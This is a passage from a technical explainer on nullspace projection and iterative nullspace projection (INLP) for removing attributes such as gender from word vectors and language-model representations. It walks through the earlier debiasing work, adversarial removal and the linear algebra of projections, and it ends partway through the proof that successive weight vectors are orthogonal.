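# Nullspace projection for removing linearly decodable attributes from neural representations

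## Attributes in word vectors and the removal of a hand-picked direction (2016 to 2019)

Nullspace projection is a method for removing a chosen attribute, such as gender or part of speech, from a neural network's vectors. Users train a simple classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors, find the directions the classifier depends on, and remove each vector's component along those directions. The classifier then gives the same output for every input. The best-known form, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), dates from 2020. Researchers in natural language processing developed it because they wanted to keep an applicant's race, gender or age out of hiring and loan decisions based on text. The method can also remove less sensitive attributes, such as tense, from word vectors.

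The idea of deleting a direction predates INLP. Researchers first tried it on gender in word vectors, and its shortcomings there explain most of INLP's design.

### Representations, linear classifiers and probes

A neural network turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers called the input's representation. For single words, a popular program called word2vec learns each word's vector only from the words that appear around it in a large body of text. One public set of word2vec vectors, trained on Google News articles, has 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. Words with similar meanings get nearby vectors, and differences between vectors also carry meaning. For example, "man" minus "woman" gives roughly the same vector as "king" minus "queen".

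The basic measuring tool is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For vectors of length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. To measure how far a word leans towards "she", one can take the dot product of its vector with the vector for "she" minus the vector for "he". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) did this for occupations in the Google News vectors. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" end. The dot products correlated moderately with American crowd workers' ratings of how gender-stereotyped the occupations were (a rank correlation of 0.51).

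A linear classifier works on the same principle, except that the direction is learned in training. For each class, it computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant. In matrix form the scores are $Wx + b$, where $x$ is the representation, $W$ has one row of weights per class, and $b$ holds the constants. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, a single row is enough, and the sign of the score determines the class.

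Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used linear classifiers to study neural networks. They trained a separate classifier, called a "probe", on each of many layers of an image-recognition network, without changing the network itself. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the probe's error rate fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The later layers cannot contain more information about the image, because each layer computes only from the one before, but a linear classifier can extract the information from them more easily. Nullspace projection concerns only the information that a linear classifier can read from a vector, which may be less than the vector contains.

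Researchers soon applied probes to language. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the general method of training a classifier to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations, and reviews its methodological limits. Probing is still common with large language models. *LPASS* (2025), a study of software vulnerability detection, describes the typical arrangement as one linear probe after each layer.

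### Row space, nullspace and projection

Suppose each word's representation has only two entries, so it can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and a gender classifier has the weights $w = (1, 1)$. Ignoring the constant term, a word at $(3, 1)$ scores $3 + 1 = 4$ and a word at $(-1, -3)$ scores $-1 - 3 = -4$. The classifier labels the first word female and the second male.

Moving a point along the arrow $(1, 1)$ changes its score, but moving it at right angles to the arrow, along $(1, -1)$, does not. The classifier's row space is the set of all linear combinations of the rows of $W$. Here $W$ has only one row, so the row space is the line through the origin along the arrow. The nullspace is the set of all $x$ with $Wx = 0$, which here is the line through the origin at right angles to the arrow. Both are subspaces, which means lines, planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts that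 pass through the origin. For a 300-entry word vector and a single row of weights, the row space is still a line, while the nullspace has 299 dimensions.

Orthogonal projection onto the nullspace moves each point to the nearest point of that subspace. In the example, $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, -3)$ both move to $(1, -1)$. Both words now score zero before the constant $b$ is added, so the classifier gives them the same label.

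In this picture, the nullspace is a line, and most words still differ in where they lie along it after the projection. If female words tend to lie further along the line than male words, a new classifier can predict gender from that position, even though the old one no longer can.

### What removal is meant to achieve

A removal method should prevent any linear classifier from predicting the attribute from the treated vectors, while keeping the vectors as useful as before for everything else. These two goals are in tension. Replacing every vector with zero would trivially achieve the first but not the second. Similarly, in the chest X-ray experiments of *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), a model with constant output provides no information about the patient's demographic group, but its score on the medical task also drops to 0.5, the level of guessing.

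*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) turns the first demand into a definition. Each vector $x_i$ in a set has a label $z_i$ for an attribute $Z$ with finitely many values. The set is *guarded* for $Z$ with respect to a family of classifiers if no classifier in the family predicts $z_i$ from $x_i$ better than always guessing the most common value. If the family consists of all linear classifiers, the attribute is *linearly guarded*. For example, if 60% of a collection of biographies describe men, always answering "man" is right 60% of the time, and gender is linearly guarded if no linear classifier does better.

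The definition measures success by accuracy and does not cover nonlinear classifiers. It applies to every linear classifier, so it is far stricter than a test of whether one particular direction has been removed. The early work on word vectors used only this weaker test.

### Deleting the direction from "he" to "she"

Bolukbasi and colleagues started from ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". The vector differences between the paired words are not parallel, because some words have other meanings (one can "man" a station or "grandfather" a regulation), different pairs carry different stereotypes, and finite text adds noise. The team therefore took the first principal component of the ten differences, the direction they have most in common, as the gender direction $g$. This component accounts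 for most of the variance among the differences.

The next step, which they called neutralizing, is an orthogonal projection. For each word that ought to be neutral, subtract the component along $g$ and rescale the result to length one:

$$w \leftarrow \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

Words such as "mother" or "queen", which are gendered by definition, should keep their gender. The team drew up a list of 218 of them from dictionary definitions and used a linear classifier to extend it to 6,449 of the 3 million entries. A further step, equalizing, adjusts pairs such as grandmother and grandfather until they differ only along $g$. Afterwards "babysit" lies exactly as close to one as to the other. (Schmidt had independently proposed something simpler in 2015: remove gender from the vectors altogether, one dimension per word pair.)

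To test the result, the team generated 150 word pairs that were related in the same way as "she" and "he" and asked crowd workers to judge them. The share of pairs that a majority judged stereotyped fell from 19% before the treatment to 6% after it. The answer to the puzzle "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard benchmarks of vector quality barely changed. The first went from 62.3 to 62.4, the second went from 54.5 to 54.1, and the third stayed at 57.0.

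The analogies deserve some caution because the usual code forbids returning any of the input words, as Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) pointed out in *Fair is Better than Sensational*. Without that restriction, the standard method completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "computer programmer", not the "homemaker" of the famous title. The formula used for the 150 pairs has a similar effect, since it gives a pair of identical words a score of zero. The drop from 19% to 6% is still a fair comparison, and the occupation scores do not depend on analogies. Nissim and colleagues agree that word vectors encode human biases but argue that analogies measure those biases badly.

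A more basic problem is that there may be no single gender direction to remove. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) compares several reasonable choices. The direction from "he" to "she" has a cosine of 0.80 with one derived from male and female first names and 0.76 with one derived from gendered word pairs, or angles of roughly 37 and 41 degrees. Removing any one of these directions therefore leaves part of the others in place.

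Bolukbasi and colleagues had seen a related problem, which they called indirect bias. The vector for "receptionist" lies closer to "softball" than to "football", although neither sport is gendered by definition. They estimated that the gender direction accounts for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After debiasing, "infielder" and "major leaguer" moved up the list of words associated with softball, and "receptionist" moved down. They had no ground truth for indirect bias and offered this only as a promising sign.

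### Gender in the clusters and neighbours

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) made the measurement in *Lipstick on a Pig*, using the vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues and a second set from Zhao and colleagues (2018). Zhao and colleagues had trained new vectors with the GloVe algorithm so that gender would collect in the last entry, which users can then drop. Gonen and Goldberg removed the words that are gendered by definition from both vocabularies. For each remaining word, the attribute was whether it had leaned male or female along the direction from "he" to "she" before the treatment.

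In the first test, they used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the treated vectors of the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two groups without labels. The groups still largely matched gender, with 92.5% agreement for the vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues and 85.6% for the GloVe set. In the second, they counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated that count with the word's own original leaning. In the third, they trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others.

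| Test by Gonen and Goldberg | Gender direction deleted: before, after | Gender-neutral GloVe: ordinary GloVe, treated |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters match gender | 99.9%, 92.5% | 100%, 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, whole vocabulary | 0.741, 0.686 | 0.773, 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747, 0.606 | 0.820, 0.792 |
| Nonlinear classifier on unseen words | 98.25%, 88.88% | 98.65%, 96.53% |

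Gender associations remain because deleting one direction out of 300 hardly changes the distance between most pairs of words. "Nurse" no longer lies nearer to "she" than to "he", but it still lies near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", whose vectors have lost the same direction. Gonen and Goldberg wrote that the gender direction offers a way to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it". They argued that a program that screens résumés can therefore learn to favour men from such neighbouring words, even when no pronouns appear.

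Of the three tests, the cluster test gives the strongest evidence about linear guarding. K-means assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the clusters is flat and the clustering is itself a linear classifier. It reaches 92.5% accuracy on a set where guessing would give 50%. The nonlinear classifier in the last row is weaker evidence, because linear guarding is not meant to protect against nonlinear classifiers.

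Gonen and Goldberg also ran a fourth test, the Word Embedding Association Test, which compares how close two sets of words lie to two other sets. Male and female names still differed significantly in their closeness to career and family words, and to arts, mathematics and science words. This result deserves less weight because Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed that the test can indicate an association where none exists if the words in the sets differ in frequency. They also showed that the choice of words can reverse the result. For example, "door" is more male than "curtain" when measured against "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when measured against "man" and "woman".

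The same paper also gives a limited guarantee for deleting directions. Word2vec and GloVe implicitly factor a large table of how often words occur together. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, if the factoring were exact, projecting out the differences of a set of word pairs would be equivalent to training on a text in which each pair's two words were interchangeable. The proof requires the full span of the differences and vectors at their original length, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues used only the main component and rescaled their vectors. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only the pairs in the set. It does not extend from "man" and "woman" to "policeman" and "policewoman", whose difference may point in another direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this is why the clusters survive.

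Another proposed repair was to project every word, including gendered ones. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* recommends this because projecting only neutral words can leave residual information among associated words. But this could not have changed the cluster result, since Gonen and Goldberg clustered only words that the original method had already projected. Ethayarajh and colleagues also note that projecting all words can break desirable relations, such as the one between king and queen.

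### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training, the rival approach, did not use hand-picked directions. It trains three networks together. An encoder turns the text into a representation, a classifier predicts the task label from it, and a second classifier, the adversary, predicts the attribute. Training adjusts the adversary to predict the attribute better and the encoder to make that prediction harder. Gradient reversal passes the representation to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the gradient (the signal used to update the weights) that flows back to the encoder by a negative number, $-\lambda$, so that each step that improves the adversary pushes the encoder in the opposite direction.

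Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an attribute has gone from a representation when the adversary ends up at chance. They trained encoders on about 160,000 tweets per data set to predict either whether a tweet's emojis had been positive or negative, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The attributes were the author's race (with the tweet's dialect as a stand-in), gender and age group, and the data were balanced so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its representations. The paper is the source of the terms "leaked", for an attribute that such a classifier can recover, and "guarded", for one that it cannot.

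| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

In every row, the adversary had finished near 50%. The attacker had the same architecture and used the same data, so it did not succeed by being more powerful. Larger adversaries, larger weights $\lambda$ and several adversaries at once helped in some settings and hurt in others. With five adversaries, the leakage of race in the sentiment task fell to 54.8%, but with ten, the main task no longer trained. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that an adversary's score during training cannot be trusted, and that only a classifier trained afterwards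 can verify removal.

A year later, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) qualified the finding. It repeated the gender and age experiments and then applied the attackers to other collections of text. On new authors from the original collection, the attackers still reached about 53 to 54%. On other collections they mostly fell to around 50%, as did attackers on encoders trained without an adversary. The leak of gender and age seems to have come largely from quirks of one sample. Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, where the leak had been largest and where Elazar and Goldberg had confirmed it on 166,000 further tweets. The advice to verify removal with a fresh classifier still holds, but the classifier should also be tested on new data. Adversarial removal has not become dependable since. In the exploratory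 X-ray runs of *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, only one of three settings with an ensemble of adversaries met the removal criterion on test data, and that setting had missed it on the development data.

Another practical drawback of adversarial training, which Ravfogel and colleagues stress, is that it requires a main task and an encoder that can be retrained. Ready-made word vectors come with neither. Projection works on any fixed set of vectors, but the subspace to remove must be known. It assumes that some subspace holds all the gender information, an assumption that *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) calls the linear bias subspace hypothesis. The differences between ten word pairs do not come close to spanning that subspace. After all ten differences, including "she" minus "he", were removed from GloVe vectors, a linear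 classifier could still distinguish male-leaning from female-leaning words with 80.7% accuracy. Removing ten directions learned by INLP instead reduced the accuracy to 54.4%. Choosing word pairs by intuition had missed too many of the directions, so the remaining problem was how to find the rest from labelled data.

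## Projecting onto the nullspace of a trained classifier (2020)

The rows of a linear classifier's weight matrix are directions that carry the attribute it predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues remove these learned directions instead of hand-picked ones. In one step of their method, they train a classifier on labelled vectors, freeze its weights $W$, and multiply every vector by a square matrix $P$, chosen so that $WPx = 0$ for every $x$. The step needs only basic linear algebra, and one can prove exactly how much it changes the vectors.

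### The part of a vector that affects the scores

The scores $Wx + b$ depend on $x$ only through the product $Wx$, whose entries are the dot products of $x$ with the rows of $W$. A vector in the nullspace has a dot product of zero with every row, and therefore with every combination of the rows. Every vector in the nullspace is therefore at right angles to every vector in the row space. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Orthogonal vectors and subspaces* explains that the dimensions of these two subspaces add up to that of the whole space. If $W$ has $r$ independent rows and $x$ has $d$ entries, the row space has $r$ dimensions and the nullspace has $d - r$.

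It follows that each vector splits in exactly one way into a row-space part and a nullspace part:

$$x = x_R + x_N, \qquad Wx = Wx_R + Wx_N = Wx_R$$

The nullspace part $x_N$ does not affect the scores, so two vectors with the same $x_R$ get identical scores. The matrix $P$ removes $x_R$ and keeps $x_N$, which makes the classifier useless.

Ravfogel and colleagues cite a 2017 privacy method by Xu and colleagues that uses the same split in the opposite way. It starts from the classifier for the main task and removes a subspace that includes that classifier's nullspace. This deletes information the task does not need, some of which may be private. But it leaves gender in place wherever the task classifier relies on gender, which is the case that matters most for fairness.

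### The formula for one row of weights

With two classes, $W$ has a single row $w$, and the row space consists of the multiples of $w$. The row-space part of $x$ is then $tw$ for some number $t$, and what remains after subtracting it must be at right angles to $w$:

$$w \cdot (x - tw) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

The length of $w$ affects the size of the scores but not the direction to delete, so one can divide $w$ by its length first. For a $w$ of length one, the formula becomes

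$$Px = x - (w \cdot x)\,w = (I - ww^\top)\,x$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and $ww^\top$ is the $d \times d$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $w_i w_j$.

Take $w = (3, 4)$ and $x = (2, 1)$. The dot product is $3 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot 1 = 10$ and the squared length of $w$ is 25, so $t = 0.4$. Subtracting $0.4 \cdot (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6)$ from $x$ gives $Px = (0.8, -0.6)$. The dot product of this point with $w$ is $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$, as it should be. The point has moved by the length of $(1.2, 1.6)$, which is 2. Written out as a matrix,

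$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

Applying $P$ a second time changes nothing, because the vector no longer has a component along $w$ to subtract. Thus $P^2 = P$, which is the definition of a projection. $P$ is also symmetric ($P^\top = P$), so the projection is orthogonal.

This is the neutralizing step of Bolukbasi and colleagues, except that the direction comes from a different source and the vector is not rescaled to length one. Rescaling keeps a vector in the nullspace, since any multiple of a nullspace vector is also in the nullspace, but it moves the vector away from its projected position.

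### Several rows and the pseudoinverse

An attribute with more than two values usually needs a classifier with several rows. Removing the component along each row in turn can fail when the rows are not orthogonal, because a later subtraction can partly undo an earlier one. Suppose the rows are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$, and $x = (2, 1, 5)$. Removing the component along the first row gives $(0, 1, 5)$, so the first row's score is zero. Removing the component along the second row then gives $(-0.5, 0.5, 5)$, which changes the first row's score to $-0.5$.

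The remedy is to find all the amounts to subtract at once. The row-space part of $x$ is a combination of the rows, $W^\top c$, where $c$ lists how much of each row to take. What remains must score zero on every row:

$$W(x - W^\top c) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad WW^\top c = Wx$$

In the example, $Wx = (2, 3)$, so the two equations are $c_1 + c_2 = 2$ and $c_1 + 2c_2 = 3$, which give $c_1 = c_2 = 1$. Subtracting one copy of each row from $x$ gives $(0, 0, 5)$, which scores zero on both rows.

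If the rows are independent, $WW^\top$ has an inverse, and solving for $c$ gives the general formula

$$P = I - W^+W, \qquad W^+ = W^\top (WW^\top)^{-1}$$

The matrix $W^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, used in place of the ordinary inverse, which exists only for some square matrices. When $W$ has a single row, $W^+$ is $w$ divided by its squared length, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

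Dependent rows are common in practice. A two-class classifier may have one row per class, with the second row equal to minus the first, and then $WW^\top$ has no inverse. The pseudoinverse still exists. Barata and Hussein (2011), in *The Moore-Penrose Pseudoinverse. A Tutorial Review of the Theory*, define it for any matrix by three conditions, which for real numbers are:

- $WW^+W = W$
- $W^+WW^+ = W^+$
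- $WW^+$ and $W^+W$ are both symmetric

They prove that exactly one matrix meets these conditions. One can find it by adding a small number $\mu$ to the diagonal of $WW^\top$, which makes that product invertible, and letting $\mu$ shrink to zero.

The conditions also show that $P = I - W^+W$ is the orthogonal projection onto the nullspace of $W$. By the first condition, $WP = W - WW^+W = 0$, so every projected vector lies in the nullspace. If $v$ is already in the nullspace, then $Wv = 0$ and $Pv = v$, so $P$ leaves it unchanged. The part that $P$ removes from a vector $x$ is $W^+Wx$. Because $W^+W$ is symmetric, this equals $W^\top (W^+)^\top x$, which is a combination of the rows of $W$ and so lies in the row space, which is orthogonal to the nullspace.

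For a classifier with rows $w$ and $-w$, with $w$ of length one, the pseudoinverse is $\tfrac{1}{2}W^\top$, and $W^+W$ is again $ww^\top$, so the redundant row does not change the projection. In general, the projection deletes as many dimensions as $W$ has independent rows, which may be fewer than the number of classes. To judge independence, numerical libraries set a tolerance below which they treat a difference as rounding error. Without it, two copies of a row that differ in the last decimal place would count as independent, and the projection would delete a second dimension in an essentially random direction.

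### The classifier's output after the projection

After projection with $P$, the scores are $WPx + b = b$ for every input, so anything computed from them, such as a predicted probability, is also constant. Ravfogel and colleagues note that when the attribute is a number, such as age, and a linear regression replaces the classifier, the regression likewise predicts the same uninformative value for every input.

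With two classes, the decision boundary is the set of points where $w \cdot x + b = 0$. It is parallel to the nullspace and coincides with it only if $b = 0$, the case Ravfogel and colleagues draw. Otherwise, all the projected vectors lie on the same side of the boundary, and the sign of $b$ determines their shared label. If 60% of the biographies in a collection describe men, the frozen classifier will be right about either 60% or 40% of them after projection. Neither number is evidence about whether gender is linearly guarded, because the projection makes the classifier give every vector the same label, whatever else the vectors contain.

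### Why no other point in the nullspace is closer

Many other operations would also reduce this classifier to a constant. One is an oblique projection, which slides each point to the nullspace along a fixed direction that is not perpendicular to it. In the example, the nullspace of $(3, 4)$ is the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 0$. Sliding $(2, 1)$ along the first axis brings it to the line at $(-4/3, 1)$, a distance of $10/3$, or about 3.33, compared with 2 for the orthogonal projection.

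The orthogonal projection always wins this comparison. Let $v$ be any vector in the nullspace, and write the step from $v$ to $x$ as two steps that meet at $Px$:

$$x - v = (x - Px) + (Px - v)$$

The first bracket is the part of $x$ that $P$ removed, so it lies in the row space. The second is a difference between two nullspace vectors, so it lies in the nullspace. The two are at right angles, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

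$$\lVert x - v \rVert^2 = \lVert x - Px \rVert^2 + \lVert Px - v \rVert^2$$

The last term is zero if $v = Px$ and positive otherwise, so $Px$ is the unique point of the nullspace nearest to $x$. In the example, the squared length of the slanted route is 11.11, the sum of 4 for the perpendicular step and 7.11 for the detour along the line. The proof works for any subspace, and *Section 38.4 Theory*, from a University of Alberta linear algebra textbook, gives it in that form.

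Ravfogel and colleagues call the orthogonal projection the "least harming linear operation" for removing what the classifier used, but they compare it only with other projections onto the whole nullspace. The proof places no condition on how another method produces $v$, so it also shows that any function that maps every vector into this nullspace, linear or not, moves each vector at least as far as $P$ does, and therefore at least as far on average.

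The proof compares only points whose scores are exactly $b$, but a classifier is equally useless if it gives every vector some other constant score. Suppose $w$ has length one and all the vectors have a dot product with $w$ of about 5. The projection moves each of them by about 5, whereas moving them to the parallel plane where the dot product is exactly 5 would hardly change them. The mean squared movement is smallest when the plane passes through the average of the data, so subtracting the average before the projection and adding it back afterwards reduces this movement whenever the average has a nonzero dot product with $w$. The result differs from $Px$ only by a shift that is the same for every vector, so the distances between vectors are the same with either method.

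The proof shows that moving $x$ to $Px$ is the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that makes $x$ indistinguishable from the other projected points to this one classifier, provided that their common score is $b$.

### Distances between vectors

Many uses of representations depend on how far apart two vectors are, for instance when a program looks up a word's nearest neighbours. The effect of the projection on these distances follows from the same right angle. For two vectors $x$ and $x'$ and a $w$ of length one, the difference $x - x'$ loses its component along $w$ and nothing else, so

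$$\lVert Px - Px' \rVert^2 = \lVert x - x' \rVert^2 - (w \cdot x - w \cdot x')^2$$

The projection reduces the squared distance between two vectors by the square of the component of their difference along $w$. When the weight matrix has several rows, the reduction is the squared length of the component of their difference in the row space. Distances therefore never grow, and two vectors with equal scores stay the same distance apart.

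The exact formula appears in the middle of a proof by Ravfogel and colleagues. The result they state, Lemma A.2, is weaker. If $d$ is the distance before the projection and $d^P$ the distance after it, the lemma reads

$$(d - d^P)^2 \le (w \cdot x - w \cdot x')^2$$

This follows because $0 \le d^P \le d$. The difference $d - d^P$ is therefore nonnegative and at most the sum $d + d^P$, so $(d - d^P)^2 \le (d - d^P)(d + d^P) = d^2 - (d^P)^2$, which is the exact decrease in squared distance.

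The bound can be very loose. If two words are 10 units apart and differ by 1 along $w$, the lemma allows their distance to shrink to 9, but it only shrinks to $\sqrt{99}$, or about 9.95. Ravfogel and colleagues write that the projection would significantly alter the distance between a very male-biased and a very female-biased word. According to the exact formula, this is true only if the difference along $w$ is a large share of the total distance between the two words.

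The formula can also be used to estimate the small change in distances that let gender persist among neighbouring words in the tests by Gonen and Goldberg. If all 300 directions contributed equally to the squared distance between two word vectors, deleting one would shrink the distance by less than 0.2%. A gender classifier's direction will usually contribute more than an equal share when the two words lie at opposite ends of it.

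Ravfogel and colleagues justify their claim by writing that, among the projections they compare, the orthogonal one has "the least impact on distances". This is correct for the distance that each vector moves, but not in general for the distances between vectors, as the running example shows. Both the orthogonal projection and the slide along the first axis leave the origin fixed, so the distance from the origin is a fair test.

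| Point | Distance from origin | Orthogonal projection: moved by, new distance | Slide along first axis: moved by, new distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.00, 1.00 | 3.33, 1.67 |
| (2, −1) | 2.24 | 0.40, 2.20 | 0.67, 1.67 |
| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.80, 0.60 | 1.33, 1.67 |

The orthogonal projection moves every point less than the slide does. But the slide better preserves the distance of $(2, 1)$ from the origin, because some of the length it adds along the line makes up for the length lost along $w$. The slide does worse for the other two points, and it moves $(0, 1)$ further from the origin than it started. Orthogonal projections are the only projections that never lengthen any distance, which is a good reason to prefer them when nothing else is known about the data, but they don't always change each distance the least.

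*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), which aims to hide attributes from nonlinear classifiers as well, still uses only orthogonal projections, on the grounds that they preserve the distances between representations. Strictly, any projection onto a subspace, orthogonal or oblique, preserves the distances between points already in that subspace. An orthogonal projection also never increases the distance between any two points, and it moves each point the shortest distance needed to reach the subspace.

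### Nearest in which units

Which point is nearest also depends on the units of the vector's entries. Suppose someone stores the second entry of every vector at four times its size, so the point $(2, 1)$ becomes $(2, 4)$. To give the same scores, the classifier's weights must change from $(3, 4)$ to $(3, 1)$. The score for this point is still $6 + 4 = 10$.

The projection has changed, however. The squared length of the new weights is 10, so we subtract exactly one copy of $(3, 1)$, and the point lands at $(-1, 3)$, which is $(-1, 0.75)$ in the original units. This point lies on the same line as $(0.8, -0.6)$ and gets the same score from the classifier, but it is about 3.01 away from $(2, 1)$ in the original units instead of 2. Measured in the new units, $(-1, 0.75)$ is the nearest point on the line, at a distance of 3.16, and $(0.8, -0.6)$ is 6.51 away.

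Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove that for vectors with at least two entries and any nonzero $w$, some invertible change of coordinates keeps all the classifier's scores but changes the result of the projection. Their proof uses a shear, which adds a multiple of one coordinate to another. The discrepancy goes away if one also converts the measure of distance to the new coordinates, so that "nearest" keeps its original meaning.

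This matters because the coordinates of a neural representation are partly arbitrary. If a network's next layer is linear, one can rescale or shear the representation and adjust that layer's weights so that the network's output stays the same. Researchers also often standardize each entry before training a classifier, which changes its units. The nearest-point proof holds in any coordinates, but it gives no reason to choose one set over another.

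### Training a new classifier on the projected vectors

The largest gap in the guarantee is that $P$ depends on one trained classifier, while linear guarding requires every linear classifier to fail. Suppose someone trains a new classifier, with weights $u$, on the projected vectors. Because $P$ is symmetric, its score can be rewritten as

$$u \cdot (Px) = (Pu) \cdot x$$

A linear classifier on the projected vectors is equivalent to one on the original vectors with the component along $w$ removed from its weights. Ravfogel and colleagues use this identity to inspect a classifier that predicts professions from word counts. Multiplying its weights by the projection matrix shows which words lose influence. The projection is limited as a way to guard the attribute because it rules out only one direction for the weights, and a new classifier can still use every direction orthogonal to $w$.

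A small example shows how that can be enough. Suppose the training data contain a female word at $(2, 1)$ and a male word at $(-2, -1)$, and training stops at $w = (3, 4)$ with $b = 0$. This classifier is perfectly accurate, with scores of 10 and $-10$. The projection moves the words to $(0.8, -0.6)$ and $(-0.8, 0.6)$, where the old classifier scores both at zero. A new classifier with weights $(4, -3)$ scores them at 5 and $-5$, so it is also perfectly accurate. The squared distance between the words was 20, and the projection removed the 16 that lay along $w$. The remaining 4 lies in the nullspace, where the new classifier can use it. If training had stopped at $w = (2, 1)$, which separates the original words just as well, the projection would have sent both words to the origin, and no classifier could have distinguished them.

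Orthogonal projection is not necessarily the least distorting way to defeat every linear classifier. The nearest-point proof assumes that the target subspace is fixed. If a method can also choose the subspace, an oblique projection fitted to the spread of the data can move the vectors less on average. LEACE, a 2023 method that Jin and colleagues describe as a one-shot guard with minimum distortion, takes this approach.

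In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues kept the orthogonal projection but applied it repeatedly. They observed that several directions often capture part of the relation between the vectors and the attribute, so a classifier trained after one projection can often still predict the attribute better than chance. They therefore trained that classifier, projected onto its nullspace as well, and continued until no new classifier succeeded.

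## Repeating the projection and the first experiments (2020)

INLP works in rounds of training and projecting, and each round removes directions that the previous rounds missed. The method works only if later rounds do not bring back what earlier rounds removed, so most of its mathematics concerns how the directions from different rounds are related.

### The algorithm

Ravfogel and colleagues start with a set of vectors $x$, their attribute labels $Z$, and a number of rounds $n$. The algorithm then runs as follows:

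1. Set $P = I$, so that the first round uses the original vectors.
2. Train a linear classifier with weights $W_i$ to predict $Z$ from the projected vectors $Px$.
3. Compute $P_i$, the orthogonal projection onto the nullspace of $W_i$.
4. Replace $P$ with $P_iP$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $n$ rounds are complete, then return $P$.

The result is a single matrix, $P = P_n \cdots P_2P_1$. Applying it to a new vector takes one multiplication and does not require the vector's attribute label.

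The procedure resembles partial least squares, an older regression method that also extracts directions one at a time. Partial least squares picks the direction with the greatest covariance with the labels and keeps it as a summary of the data, whereas INLP takes its directions from a trained classifier and removes them from the data.

In principle, the rounds should continue until $Z$ is linearly guarded. Ravfogel and colleagues instead fixed the number of rounds in their experiments, at between 35 and 300. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties a language model relies on. Its rule was to stop when the latest classifier scored within one percentage point of the majority guess on held-out development data. Accuracy on the training data would be a poor guide, because a linear classifier can fit even random labels when the vectors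 have more dimensions than there are examples.

A fixed number of rounds can continue well after the classifier has fallen close to chance. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, reran the 35-round word-vector experiment. Accuracy fell close to chance after 12 rounds with three classes (34.9%) and after 14 rounds with two (50.5%). More than half of the 35 rounds therefore removed directions that were almost useless for predicting gender.

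For an attribute with two values, the classifier has one row of weights, so each round removes one dimension. Vectors that originally spanned $r$ dimensions therefore still span at least $r - n$ after $n$ rounds. With $k$ values, the usual classifier has one row per value, and a round removes up to $k$ dimensions. Elazar and colleagues removed 41 types of grammatical relation from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, whose vectors have 768 entries. They counted 41 directions for each of 18 rounds, or 738 in total. The same count for a second set of BERT vectors was 820, but the vectors have only 768 entries, so some of those rounds must have removed fewer than 41 new dimensions.

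The process always ends, because it cannot remove more dimensions than the vectors have. But it may reduce every vector to zero, in which case the attribute is linearly guarded only because the vectors no longer hold any information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that enough rounds can destroy all the information in a representation. They also found that INLP removes more of the information needed for the task when the attribute and the task are more correlated.

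### Why successive weight vectors are orthogonal

For an attribute with two values, let $w_1$ be the weights from the first round. After the projection, every training vector is perpendicular to $w_1$. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the weights $w_2$ from the second round are also perpendicular to $w_1$ if the loss is convex and training starts from $w_2 = 0$ and uses stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent takes one example at a time and moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss on that example.

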